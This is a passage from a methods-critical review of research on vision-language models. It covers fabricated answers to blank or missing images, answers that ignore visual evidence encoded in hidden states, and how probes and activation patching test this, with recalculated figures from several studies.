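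The test does not show whether the same models misreport real photographs. A black rectangle is far easier to register than the colour of a traffic light, and Hong and Quan do not claim that the models encode the details a question asks about. Some questions also have a sensible answer without the image, but the test counts that answer as a fabrication.

The boundaries between the categories are rough. Raising the threshold for D from 0.5 to 2.0 lowers the share of fabrications from 35.8% to 14.7%. About 30% of the responses in the "ignores the image" category were refusals, which is odd if the blank image made no real difference to the model.

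Hong and Quan's label for the 5.6%, "perceptual blindness", is also doubtful if it means that the model lacked the information. Molmo2-4B accounts for 86% of these cases, yet a probe on its hidden states could distinguish black rectangles from photographs with over 99% accuracy at every layer. This information barely raised the probability that the model would report a blank image.

### How refusals became fabrications

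The last column of the table comes from an error that Hong and Quan have since corrected. Earlier versions of their paper put the overall share of fabrications at 75.9% and the share of refusals at zero.

The error was in the final step. Hong and Quan compared the response to the black rectangle with the prepared sentence whose probability had risen most, and labelled the response a fabrication if its average log-probability per token was higher. They did this without reading the response, having assumed that any response to a blank image must be made up.

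But a model that picks the most probable token at each step will nearly always produce a more probable text than a sentence someone else wrote, even when its own text is a refusal. If a model wrote "The image you provided is completely black", the old rule would label this a fabrication because the wording was more probable than "The image is completely black". The response was the more probable text in 6,827 of the 6,828 cases that reached the final step, and 4,299 of those responses were refusals.

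The results for Qwen3-VL-32B already suggested a problem with the old rule, which labelled 98.9% of the model's cases as fabrications even though it invented an answer for only 1.1% of blank images. The correction also changed the rank correlation between accuracy and fabrication across the nine models from +0.60 to −0.65, which means that more accurate models tend to fabricate less.

To identify a misreport, researchers have to compare the evidence with what the answer says. The old rule compared the probabilities of two texts, but two texts can agree in content and still differ in probability. Testing the rule on responses already known to be honest would also have helped, because a rule that labels almost every response a misreport can't distinguish honest models from dishonest ones.

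The labelling mistake may have spoiled an attempt to stop the model inventing answers. Hong and Quan trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,087 cases that the old rule had labelled as fabrications, using its answer to the photograph as the good example and its response to the blank image as the bad one. Afterwards, the model invented answers for 99.7% of blank images, up from 45.8%. They suggest that it memorised the preferred answers, but the training may instead have taught it not to refuse. On the test questions, about 65% of this model's supposed fabrications were refusals, so if the training cases were similar, most of the bad examples were honest refusals.

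### Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL

In the corrected figures, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B registered the blank but fabricated an answer in 25.5% of cases, compared with 3.9% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model of about the same size. Their accuracy with the real photographs was similar (72.1% and 75.1%). Hong and Quan suspect that Alibaba changed the later stages of training, which teach a model how to respond to users, but their data can't separate the effect of this from that of other changes. If they are right, the newer model may be no better at seeing and may only have learned when to refuse.

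Hong and Quan also conclude that larger models of the same generation fabricate more. This holds for Llama 3.2, which invented answers for a total of 45.8% of blank images at 11 billion parameters and 76.4% at 90 billion.

We think the conclusion is wrong for Qwen2.5-VL, where the total fell from 45.8% at 7 billion parameters to 40.4% at 72 billion. The "fabricates" category grew because the larger model had far fewer cases in the "ignores the image" category. When Hong and Quan replaced the black rectangle with random noise, even the narrower "fabricates" category shrank as the model got larger, from 46.2% to 6.9%. A model's rate of fabrication therefore depends heavily on the kind of empty image it receives.

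### Blurred images

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) removed visual information gradually, rather than all at once with a black rectangle. They blurred each image in seven steps until the outlines of objects disappeared. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.6 model on questions from 12 benchmarks, and checked whether each answer stayed the same at every level of blur.

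Let Eᵢ be 1 if the answer at level i matches the answer to the sharp image, and 0 if it doesn't. The answer has survived to level i if

Cᵢ = E₁ × E₂ × … × Eᵢ = 1

A single change makes the product zero from then on, even if the model later returns to its first answer. This removes many accidental matches. A model that guessed yes or no at random each time would match its original answer at all seven blurred levels about once in 128 tries.

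Averaged over the benchmarks, 32% of the smaller Qwen model's answers stayed the same through the strongest blur, as did 29% of the larger one's and 48% of LLaVA's. On RePOPE, the version of POPE with corrected labels, accuracy on all questions fell from 92.7% with sharp images to 56.8% with the strongest blur. About half of the answers never changed, and 93.3% of those were correct. Zhou and colleagues conclude that many answers counted as correct on benchmarks don't depend on the visual detail the benchmarks are supposed to test.

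The 93.3% is weaker evidence for this than it appears. If an answer never changes, it is the same answer the model gave for the sharp image, so the figure only measures how accurate those original answers were.

Consider a hypothetical model that uses the image to answer questions about sharp images, gets 93% of them right, and answers "no" whenever it can't detect the object. It is asked 1,000 questions, half of them about absent objects. With sharp images, it answers "no" correctly 465 times and wrongly 35 times. Under the strongest blur it answers "no" to everything, so its overall accuracy is 50%. Those 500 earlier "no" answers therefore stay the same, and 93% of them are correct. These figures are close to the real ones, even though the hypothetical model used every sharp image.

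An unchanged answer can also be justified if the blurred image still contains enough evidence, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge. A blurred beach, for example, is still blue at the top and yellow at the bottom. In other cases, the model seems to rely on associations instead. Qwen2.5-VL-7B said that cows were eating hay when the correct answer was grains. As the blur increased, its explanation shifted from claims about the picture to the general fact that cows eat hay, but its answer stayed the same.

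If blurring the image changes an answer, the answer did not come from the question alone. If the answer stays the same, it may have come from the sharp details, the coarse features that remain after blurring, a language prior or a fixed habit of saying "no". The 1-in-128 calculation doesn't exclude such a habit, because a model that always says "no" never changes its answer.

Editing an image so that the right answer changes, as with the blue banana, is a stronger test. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models on altered versions of classic visual illusions and compared the results with matched controls. When models kept giving the same answer, the likely cause varied by model. In GPT-5, memory seemed to override the image, while Claude Opus 4.1 showed competition between memory and perception. The Qwen models seemed to have trouble processing the images.

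Matched controls make this kind of diagnosis possible from answers alone. Suppose a model reports that one line is longer than another in an ordinary drawing, but fails to report an equal difference in a famous illusion. A general inability to detect differences of that size can't explain the error. But the answers don't show whether the familiar picture affected what the model encoded or only what it answered.

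### Missing images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions such as "What type of fracture is visible in this chest X-ray?" and sent them to models with no image attached. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. For most models, the rate rose to 90–100% with the extra instructions that benchmark evaluations often use. Asadi and colleagues call these descriptions *mirages*.

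Mirages could do harm if an upload fails without anyone noticing. Asadi and colleagues repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro for diagnoses from five types of medical image without supplying any images. It diagnosed disease far more often than it called the result normal, and its common diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma.

They then gave four models the questions from six benchmarks without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70–80% of their usual accuracy. This figure understates how much the models rely on images, because it includes answers that are right by chance. On MicroVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about microscope images with up to five options, GPT-5.1 got 61.5% right with images and 43.8% without them, so it kept 71% of its accuracy. If guessing gives 20%, we calculate that it kept about 57% of its advantage over guessing, which is still a lot for a test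 of vision.

The wording of a question can reveal a lot about its answer. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on more than 570,000 chest X-ray questions with the images removed. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading VLM in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its training gave it an advantage over the other models, so the result is stronger evidence about the benchmark than about how those models normally answer.

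GPT-5.1 was less accurate when it was told that the image was missing and asked for a best guess than when the image was left out without comment. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, accuracy was lower with the request to guess in 23 of 30 subjects and higher in only five. Asadi and colleagues infer that when the model behaves as if an image were present, it draws on hidden patterns in the questions that it doesn't use when guessing. Neither condition included an image, so vision can't explain the difference. But the request to guess might have made the model more cautious or led it to reason less carefully. Either way, benchmark designers who use such a request to find questions that don't need an image will miss some of them.

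To get a fairer test of vision, Asadi and colleagues discarded every question that any of three models had answered correctly without an image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. GPT-5.1 answered 67.1% of the 428 remaining MMMU-Pro questions correctly with images. It had answered all 428 incorrectly without images, so the images must have helped with many of them.

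GPT-5.1 answered only 15.4% of the 240 remaining MicroVQA questions correctly, below the 20% expected from guessing at random among five options. The selection favours questions whose wording points to a wrong answer, so the model may often have repeated that answer even when it had the image. It may also have been unable to make out the relevant details.

If a model answers correctly without an image, it didn't need to see the image to answer, but it may still use the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues accept this limit and say they don't claim that models never use images.

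### Looking for mirages when the image is present

Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, tested whether models sometimes behave in the same way when they do have an image. They collected answers with and without images from Ovis2.5-2B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model. They labelled an answer given with the image "mirage-like" if it agreed with the answer given without the image and used similar words, and "non-mirage-like" if the model, when it had no image, had said it couldn't answer. They left out cases where the model described a missing image but gave a different answer once it had the real one.

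These labels are only a rough guide to whether the model used the image. A model that calls a banana yellow first without the photograph and then with it may have ignored the photograph, or may have used it and reached the same answer.

Ben-Levi and colleagues then trained probes to predict the label from hidden states recorded while the model had the image. To keep the probes from relying on the topic, the researchers reworded each question four times and looked for pairs of rewordings that received opposite labels for the same image. On these pairs, simple probes on the main hidden states were right 57–75% of the time, depending on the model and benchmark, compared with 45–67% for a classifier that used only the words of the answers. The probes did better in every comparison, by 1 to 13 percentage points, so the wording that this classifier could detect doesn't fully explain their success.

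Another kind of probe, which used the difference between the hidden states with and without the image, reached 97%. This input gave it an unfair advantage, because the labels depend on what the model said without the image. The probe may only have detected whether the model was refusing to answer when it had no image.

The probes worked best on VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans. Ben-Levi and colleagues suggest that mirages there have a different cause. In their account, a model sometimes answers from the text alone, and sometimes builds a false image internally and answers from that. To measure how much the text helps, they define a *Prior Harnessing Index*:

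PHI = log P(right answer | question) − log P(right answer | "What is the answer?")

Ovis had an average PHI of 1.20 on MMMU-Pro, so reading the question typically made the right answer about 3.3 times as probable. On VQA-RAD the average was −0.41, which means the question typically made the right answer about a third less probable. Ben-Levi and colleagues argue that the text can't explain the mirages on VQA-RAD, and that the model must be relying on false images.

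A low PHI shows that the text gives little help towards the right answer. The text could still lead the model to a wrong answer, which the model would then give with or without the image. Many VQA-RAD questions are also yes/no questions, so a habit of saying "no" could produce matching answers without any false visual content. Ben-Levi and colleagues describe their two causes as a hypothesis and their evidence as correlational. To test the hypothesis, researchers would need to find the false visual content in the hidden states and show that changing it changes the answer.

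## Reading visual evidence from hidden states

To train a probe for the colour of bananas, researchers run the VLM on several hundred photographs of yellow and blue bananas, save one hidden state per photograph from a chosen layer and position, and label each state with the banana's true colour. They train the probe on most of these examples and test it on the rest.

The simplest probe is linear. If the hidden state is a list of d numbers, h₁ to h_d, the probe computes

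score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

and predicts "blue" when the score is above zero. Training sets the weights w and the constant b. If the probe labels 95 of 100 new photographs correctly, this classifier can extract the colour from these hidden states. Success means no more than that. As Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, point out, a failed linear probe only shows that the information isn't available in linear form.

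### Controls

A linear probe often has more weights than training examples, so it can fit almost any labels, including random ones. Accuracy on the training images is therefore uninformative, and even accuracy on new images can be misleading if they resemble the old ones. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a control for probes of language models, in which they gave each word a random but fixed label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. If a probe learns the random labels about as well as real ones, its high accuracy is weak evidence of how the model organises information.

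A stricter test uses values of the property that were left out of training. Tartaglini and colleagues trained probes to read the position of a coloured shape on an 8-by-8 scatter plot. The training images covered every horizontal and every vertical position but only 48 of the 64 combinations. The test used the other 16, so a probe that had memorised combinations would fail.

Researchers also need to compare the probe with simple baselines, such as a classifier that gets only the words of the question or the average colour of the image. If a baseline does as well as the probe, using the hidden states has not improved the prediction.

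### Choosing a layer and a position

Researchers often train a probe at every layer and report the best result. If they use the test images to choose the layer, some of the score is luck. El-Shangiti, Nurgazy and colleagues (2026), in *The Count Is There, but Misaligned*, chose layers this way in a counting study with 234 test images per dataset. An accuracy of 80% on 234 images has a standard error of about 2.6 points, so the best of several dozen layers could easily score a few points too high. The problem nearly disappears with 10,000 test images.

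The choice of token position can matter much more. In *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026) trained probes to predict the answers to yes/no questions about documents, such as "Is the background black?" For most models and tasks, probes on the average hidden state of the image tokens had accuracy close to chance (50%). Probes on the last token were the most accurate.

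The image tokens may still contain the information even if a probe can't predict the answer from them. Because the image comes before the question, the hidden states at the image positions can't reflect whether the question asks about a black background or a white one, even if the colour is clear. Kawasaki and colleagues suggest this explanation and add that averaging over the whole image may dilute local details. Training the probe to predict the colour instead of the answer would test whether the image positions contain the information.

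### How many errors are misreports?

Most probing studies report how accurate a probe is. Veikherman and colleagues instead estimate how often the evidence was present when the model got the answer wrong:

μ = P(evidence present | wrong answer)

The remaining errors, 1 − μ, are perception failures. LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered questions about the colour, material or shape of one object in a crowded everyday photograph. Each question listed the permitted answers: 11 colours, 15 materials or 5 shapes.

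Their probe, VELens, doesn't read the hidden states directly. For a red traffic light, it works as follows:

1. Take the image positions inside a box that marks the traffic light.
2. At each position and layer, use the logit lens to rank every entry in the vocabulary.
3. Calculate what share of the entries for other colours rank below "red". Each colour has four entries, because of capital letters and spaces, and only the best-ranked entry for "red" counts. If it beats 36 of the 40 entries for the other ten colours, the score is 0.9.
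4. Average the scores over the box, which leaves one number per layer.
5. Combine these numbers in a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the traffic light is red. The evidence for red counts as present if this probability passes a threshold.

The regression has only about 30 weights, one per layer, compared with thousands for an ordinary linear probe. Veikherman and colleagues trained the regression on the dataset's labels, which list attributes each object has and attributes it lacks.

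Their other probe, which tests for the object, works best when it measures how strongly the words "traffic light" in the question attend to positions inside the box compared with those outside it.

The rank-based probe had an AUROC of 0.97 for LLaVA and 0.94 for Qwen on colour, compared with 0.93 and 0.92 for ordinary linear probes. Shape was harder (0.91 and 0.87), perhaps because a small patch can reveal a table's colour but not its outline. A version that shared one set of weights across values also beat the alternatives on values absent from its training data, so it hadn't just memorised what each colour looks like.

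The two probes together found evidence for the right answer in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's.

### Working out the bounds

These percentages would equal μ only if the probes were never wrong. To allow for their errors, Veikherman and colleagues edited the images in ways that should leave the right answer unchanged. They added noise to the object to weaken the evidence and blurred everything around it to make the evidence stand out.

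Let N be the share of errors in which the probes find no evidence. Some of these are true perception failures. If the probes correctly come back negative on a share q of all perception failures, then those cases contribute q(1 − μ) to N. Evidence that the probes missed can only add to this, so

N ≥ q(1 − μ)

Nobody can measure q directly, because nobody knows which errors are perception failures. Veikherman and colleagues therefore assume that q is at least N₋, the share of the same errors in which the probes find nothing once the object is noisy. In other words, the probes should come back negative at least as often when the evidence is missing as when noise has only weakened it. This gives

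μ ≥ 1 − N/N₋

For LLaVA, N is 100% − 84.4% = 15.6%. The published bound implies that N₋ was about 69.3%, so

μ ≥ 1 − 0.156/0.693 ≈ 77.5%

For Qwen, N is 30.0% and N₋ works out at about 76.9%, which gives a lower bound of 61.0%.

The upper bound uses the blurred surroundings in the same way, and assumes that the probes detect real evidence at least as often as they do in these clearer images. The bound was of little use because blurring the surroundings raised detection in LLaVA's errors only from 86.5% to 88.8% in the experiment that varied the images. By our calculation, this allows μ to be as high as 97%.

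The assumption behind the lower bound is partly reasonable, because Veikherman and colleagues used moderate noise that left the objects recognisable. Many of the noisy images must therefore still have contained evidence. At the strongest noise setting, which destroyed most of the object, detection fell to 10.4%.

But the assumption could fail if the probes respond to something other than the attribute itself. Fire engines are usually red, so a probe may rank "red" highly because the hidden state identifies a fire engine, even if the model never encoded this one's colour. Noise removes this cue by making the fire engine harder to recognise, so the probes could give more false positives on real perception failures than on noisy images. The way errors are selected partly reduces this risk, because a model that relied on the same association would have correctly answered "red" and the case wouldn't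 be among the errors.

Misreports would remain the majority of LLaVA's errors unless the probes found evidence in more than 69% of its perception failures, and the bound puts that figure at no more than 31%. For Qwen, the threshold is 40% and the bound is 23%. So if the assumption fails, the conclusion that most errors are misreports is still fairly secure for LLaVA, but less so for Qwen.

### The probe's easier task

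Whatever the bounds, a positive result doesn't mean that the model had reached the right answer and then given another. Both the model and the probe have the list of possible answers, but only the probe has the object's location. The model has to find the right object in photographs that contain more than 17 on average. If the model reads the colour of a green sign next to the traffic light, VELens still decodes red from the correct box.

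That error still counts as a misreport, but the model may never have connected the colour with the object in the question. Veikherman and colleagues include failures to locate and route information in their category, so this possibility doesn't undermine their estimate. It does affect how a developer should respond, since better visual search might fix more of these errors than any change to how the model phrases answers.

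The researchers also give the probe the right answer. VELens checks the evidence for "red" against a threshold without comparing it with the evidence for "green". If the four entries for "green" rank above "red" everywhere in the box, but "red" ranks above all the other colours, the score is still 0.9. Whether this passes depends on the fitted weights, but a positive result doesn't guarantee that the hidden states held stronger evidence for the right answer than for the one the model gave. Comparing the probe's results for both answers on every error would help.

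Finally, some of the errors may be disagreements about labels. Veikherman and colleagues merged the dataset's descriptions into five shapes, and "octagonal" became "triangular". A model that called a stop sign "round" would be wrong by this standard, but most people's answers would be wrong too. The probe learned the merged labels in training, while the model had no access to them. We doubt that such cases are common enough to change the overall result.

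### Reading evidence without training a classifier

The idea that VLMs fail to use what they encode predates these estimates. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared VLMs with a direct readout of their own vision encoders on six visual tasks, including judging depth and matching points between two photographs. The VLMs did much worse than their encoders and often scored close to chance.

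Fu and colleagues considered three explanations. The first was that visual information degrades on its way through the model, but readouts at every layer were about as accurate as the vision encoder alone. The second was poor prompts. Training up to ten extra input vectors to serve as a better prompt helped a little, but the gains soon levelled off. The third was that the language model makes poor use of the visual information. When they fine-tuned the vision encoder, the projection step and the language model separately, training the language model helped most. This supports the third explanation, though the language model is usually also by far the largest component and so has the most room to adapt.

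*VLMs Need Words* (Shahgir, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach to match points across images. Each question marks a reference point in one image and four candidates in another. The readout compares the hidden states at the reference point with those at each candidate and picks the most similar candidate. It has no trained classifier, so it can't have learned the task from labels. However, it is given the exact locations of the points, and the paper reports its result at the best layer.

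| Accuracy (%), chance is 25% | Model's best answer | Similarity readout |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, parts with a name (a bicycle pedal) | 65.3 | 68.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, parts without a name | 47.9 | 61.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, familiar shapes | 99.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, invented shapes | 57.1 | 86.1 |
| Gemma3-12B, familiar faces | 50.4 | 51.8 |
| Gemma3-12B, unfamiliar faces | 36.5 | 42.1 |

For Qwen3-VL-8B, the gap almost disappears when the item to match has a name. Shahgir and colleagues argue that VLMs turn what they see into words and then compare the words, which goes wrong when no word fits. Two other results support this. Step-by-step reasoning lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on invented shapes from 57.1% to 37.7%, apparently because the model wrote misleading descriptions. Teaching models arbitrary names for the shapes improved their matching.

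### Counting

Counting is a useful test because the right answer is a single number. El-Shangiti and colleagues gave four open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters simple images of one to nine objects, and trained probes on the hidden states at the last position to predict the true count. With one exception, every type of probe averaged an F1 above 80%, and the scores for Qwen3-VL-8B were close to perfect. Small probes did about as well as a larger neural network, which suggests that the count was already in the hidden states rather than computed by the probes.

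They also trained probes to predict the count that the model would give. These scored highest near the final layers, while the probes for the true count levelled off earlier. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the models encode the right number well before they produce an answer. The middle layers may instead contain rough information about quantity, which a probe trained on hundreds of labelled examples can turn into an exact count even though the model can't.

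To compare the two kinds of probe, they also measured how closely the weights align. For the non-linear probes, the overlap was close to zero. This is hard to interpret because two lists of thousands of weights can be nearly unrelated by chance. We would want to know how much two probes overlap when they learn the same labels from different starting points.

Pang, Hou and colleagues (2026) built a small VLM for *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* and trained it to count up to 49 black stones on a Go board and up to 99 characters in a text. It counted perfectly up to 49 stones, but its accuracy dropped to zero at 50. They then trained a probe, using only boards with up to 49 black stones, to detect whether each point on the board held a black stone. Adding up the probe's detections gave the correct count for boards with up to 120 black stones.

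In this case the researchers did the counting. Each image token corresponded to one point on the board, so the probe only had to distinguish a black stone from a white one or an empty point. A simple classifier could probably have done that from the pixels. The result rules out the possibility that crowded stones blur together in the encoder, but it doesn't show that the hidden states contain the total. Better evidence that they do comes from a different test, in which Pang and colleagues asked the model whether a board and a text contained the same number of items. For 50 to 99 stones, the model was right more than 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so it must have had some usable information about quantities it couldn't name.

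They found a similar gap in Qwen3-VL-32B, a much larger model. On small boards, the model began to make mistakes when there were more than about five stones and was almost always wrong once there were 15, while the probe's total was off by less than 0.1 stones on average. The probe's accuracy stayed above 99% through the first 40 layers of the decoder and declined slightly in the last 20.

A probe for number can also succeed by measuring something else. In *Numerosity VLM*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on images of 1 to 100 coloured dots and found information about number early in the vision encoders of both strong and weak models. In the weak models, this information faded in the later layers of the decoder. But all the dots in these images were the same size, so more dots meant more coloured area, and a probe could do well by measuring area alone. Testing the probes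 on the benchmark's images with constant total area would show how much they rely on it.

### Documents and charts

In the document study, Kawasaki and colleagues compared probes with answers on four yes/no tasks. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-VL-32B before and after fine-tuning all layers of its language model on each task. The probe column gives accuracy at the best layer before fine-tuning. We calculated the last column. If a probe is right on 93 of every 100 questions and the model on 68, the probe must be right on at least 25 of the 32 questions the model gets wrong.

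| Task | Answers (%) | Probe (%) | Answers after fine-tuning (%) | Model's errors that the probe gets right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 68.0 | 92.8 | 92.3 | at least 77% |
| Exact spelling of a word | 54.4 | 79.8 | 68.1 | at least 56% |
| Parts of a page, such as titles | 66.5 | 92.9 | 83.4 | at least 79% |
| Comparisons in charts | 63.3 | 70.5 | 66.5 | at least 19% |

Guessing would be right on half of the errors, so the first and third tasks provide the clearest evidence that the model had information it didn't use. However, the questions are not typical, because Kawasaki and colleagues kept only the 22% that a smaller Qwen2.5-VL model had answered incorrectly. This probably lowered the larger model's accuracy too.

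The comparison also favours the probe, which learned each task from about 75,000 to 100,000 labelled examples while the model had none. Fine-tuning gives the model similar help, and it closed most of the gap on colours and shapes. On spelling, a gap of 16 points remained, so a lack of practice with the task doesn't fully explain the difference. The original model may also have had a poor criterion for saying yes, which the probe's constant b corrects automatically. Comparing d′ for the probe and the model's answers would remove that advantage.

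*Response Wide Shut?* (2025) used probes to compare the encoder, the projection step and the decoder. Tartaglini and colleagues also compared different parts of the model. In three VLMs, they could read the position of every shape on a scatter plot from the vision encoder with 100% accuracy. But LLaMA-3.2's accuracy at listing the coordinates fell from 91% on the simplest plots to 20% on complex ones, and LLaVA-OneVision's fell from 60% to 20%. Supplying the correct coordinates as text improved both models' answers to simple questions about the plots, so the later arithmetic was not the main problem.

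The probes were less accurate in the language models than in the encoders. Accuracy dropped sharply in LLaVA-OneVision and never recovered, but it stayed relatively high in InternVL3, which was also the best at listing coordinates. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that the problem lies in the transfer from vision to language. If the transfer destroys the position information, LLaVA-OneVision's errors are perception failures by our definition, even though its encoder is perfect, because the language model never receives that information. If the transfer only makes the positions harder for a linear probe to read, the errors could still be misreports.

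### Conflicting captions

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) showed four 7-billion-parameter models pictures with false captions, such as a picture of a dog with the caption "A photo of a cat". They asked the models either what was in the image or what the caption said. Accuracy was nearly always lower than when the model had only the image or only the caption, and most wrong answers matched the source that the question didn't ask about.

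On one set of photographs, probes on layers after the early ones could identify both the true object and the object in the caption with high accuracy, whichever one the question asked for. Another probe could tell whether the image and caption agreed, with accuracy close to 100% in the final layers. So the models' hidden states still contained information about the image and about its conflict with the caption.

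The image and the caption varied in how prominent they were in the hidden states. Hua and colleagues clustered the hidden states without labels, then checked whether the clusters matched the images or the captions better. On a set of small, low-resolution pictures, Qwen2.5-VL's hidden states clustered by caption even when the question was about the image, and its answers about the image were poor. Across models and datasets, the difference in how well the clusters matched the two sources correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.94).

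That correlation is less informative than it looks because it uses hidden states from the last layer. The output layer turns these directly into an answer, so they should resemble the answer the model is about to give. The probe results are more useful because they show that the other answer was still available.

### When the probe fails too

Some errors look like perception failures. VELens found no visual evidence in 15.6% of LLaVA's errors and 30.0% of Qwen's. Given the lower bounds on misreports, perception failures could account for up to 22.5% and 39.0%. In the chart task, the best probe on Qwen2.5-VL-32B was right only 70.5% of the time, so better use of the information it recovered could not have helped much. For Gemma3-12B, the readout for familiar faces was barely better than the model's answers.

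But a failed probe doesn't prove that the information is absent, because the information may be encoded in a form the probe can't detect. The exception in the counting study of El-Shangiti and colleagues was a linear probe that predicted the count as one number on a scale. It did badly, especially in later layers, while a probe with a separate set of weights for each count succeeded on the same hidden states. If they had tried only the first probe, they might have concluded that the models didn't represent the number of objects.

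The face results may have a similar explanation. Shahgir and colleagues included only celebrities that each model could recognise, so Gemma3-12B must encode something about who they are. The same readout reached 61.2% on the smaller Gemma3-4B. Overall similarity between hidden states may be a poor measure of identity in the larger model, because two photographs can also be similar in pose or lighting.

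The chart result is ambiguous in another way. To answer "Is Pale Green the minimum?", a model has to compare several values. If the model never compared them, a probe at the last position will fail even if all the values are present at the image positions. The model would then have the visual information but have failed to reason about it.

*LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) tested three VLMs after reducing how much context the vision encoder's image features carried. The language decoder could largely make up for the loss and recover the model's performance. A probe on the weakened features alone could therefore suggest a perception failure even when the full model answers correctly.

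Researchers can estimate how often a probe misses visual evidence by running it on questions that the model answers correctly and could not have answered from its language prior or by a lucky guess. For example, if the model correctly says that a banana in an image is blue and the probe finds no evidence of the color, the probe has missed information that must have been there. The miss rate may be higher on images that the model gets wrong, where the evidence is probably weaker. But if a probe often misses evidence even when the model answers correctly, its failure to find evidence is a poor reason to diagnose a perception failure.

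## Testing whether the evidence drives the answer

A probe that reads "blue" from a model's hidden states shows that the information is there, but the model may never use it. For example, a hidden state could have only two numbers. The first is +1 for a blue banana and −1 for a yellow one. The second usually equals the first, but the language prior can make it −1 when the banana is blue. If the output layer reads only the second number, the model will sometimes say "yellow" even though a probe on the first number is right every time.

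The first number is *decodable*, but only the second is *causally used*, meaning that changing it can change the answer. Good probe controls concern only what is decodable, as does the estimate by Veikherman and colleagues that most errors are misreports.

How to fix the errors depends on this difference. If the evidence for blue affects the answer but the prior outweighs it, strengthening that evidence could help. If the later layers don't use the evidence, strengthening it will do nothing, and the model would need training to use it.

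### Swapping hidden states between runs

In activation patching, researchers copy hidden states from a *donor* run into a *receiving* run, at the positions and layer they choose. Good experiments also copy states from unrelated runs as a control, because any large disturbance can change an answer.

A swap can only transfer what the donor run contained. States from a run on an ordinary yellow banana can change the answer from "blue" to "yellow", but we shouldn't expect them to change it from "yellow" to "blue".

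The choice of positions also affects the result. If a researcher replaces only the last position at a middle layer, later layers can still get information about the receiving image from the image positions. If the researcher replaces every position, later layers have no information from the receiving image, so the first word of the answer must be the one the donor run would have produced. This holds at every layer, so a full swap can't show which layer matters. Later words can differ because the model computes them at new positions, which still pass through the unaltered lower layers.

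### Recoloured objects

Nooralahzadeh and colleagues patched nine of their ten VLMs, using 100 recoloured objects for each. They took the states at every position in one layer from a run on the ordinary picture (a yellow banana) and put them into a run on the recoloured one (a blue banana). The layer was near the point where the logit lens first ranks the image's colour above the object's usual colour. The answer switched from the image's colour to the usual colour in 60–84% of cases, compared with 0–1% when they replaced only the state at the last position.

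They conclude that the chosen layer causally affects the answer. But a full swap at any layer would have had the same effect on the answer's first word. The 60–84% figure mostly reflects how often a model names the unusual colour for the recoloured object and the usual colour for the ordinary one. None of the 900 swaps moved an answer towards the image's colour, which they treat as evidence that the influence runs in one direction. We think this result follows from the choice of donor images, none of which showed the unusual colour.

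In seven of the nine models, replacing only the image positions had at least 97% of the effect of the full swap, while replacing only the text positions flipped 0–2% of answers. So at these layers, the colour information that determines the answer is still mostly at the image positions. In Qwen2-VL-7B and InternVL2-8B, replacing only the image positions had just 70% and 81% of the full effect, which suggests that some of the information had already moved to the text positions.

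These swaps mostly show what happens when the model is right, because an answer can only flip from "blue" to "yellow" if it was already "blue". To study the errors, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues measured how strongly the models encoded the change of colour, using the distance between the hidden states for the recoloured and ordinary pictures. The average distance for right answers was between 0.81 and 1.20 times the average for wrong ones, depending on the model. Probes were also about equally confident in both groups. They conclude that the models encode the colour just as well when they answer wrongly.

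This comparison has two problems. The distance includes every difference between the two pictures' hidden states, and the paper acknowledges that probes trained on specific colours would be a better test. The sorting into right and wrong answers is also doubtful. InternVL2-8B got 43% of the recoloured objects wrong by the final-layer scores used for sorting, but only 16% of its answers were wrong in a later experiment on 293 of the same images. If many of the supposed errors were right answers, the two groups would look alike even if real errors had weaker encoding.

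Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also report that, across seven models, the final gap between the two colours' scores predicted a model's success far better than encoding strength did (rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.20). But they define success as the image's colour having the higher final score, so a larger gap in that colour's favour almost necessarily accompanies more success.

In that later experiment, the researchers tried to strengthen the visual evidence by taking the average difference between the hidden states for recoloured and ordinary pictures and adding it at every position in an early layer. Accuracy rose by 1.4 to 3.4 points in three models. In InternVL2, 16 answers improved and 6 got worse. A more selective version, which first split the hidden states into many separate features, raised accuracy by 2.0 to 3.8 points. These results are for the best of five layers, so they are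 probably a little too high.

All the objects in this test had unusual colours, so making the model less likely to name usual colours in general would also raise accuracy. Applying the same change to ordinary bananas would show whether the model gets better at reporting colours or only becomes more likely to name unusual ones.

### Animals with extra legs

Besides their blur experiment, Zhou and colleagues studied 197 pairs of images in which one image was edited to change a familiar count, such as by giving an ostrich three legs instead of two. Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the ordinary images but only 6 of the edited ones. For 131 of those 138 ordinary images, it gave the same number for the edited version.

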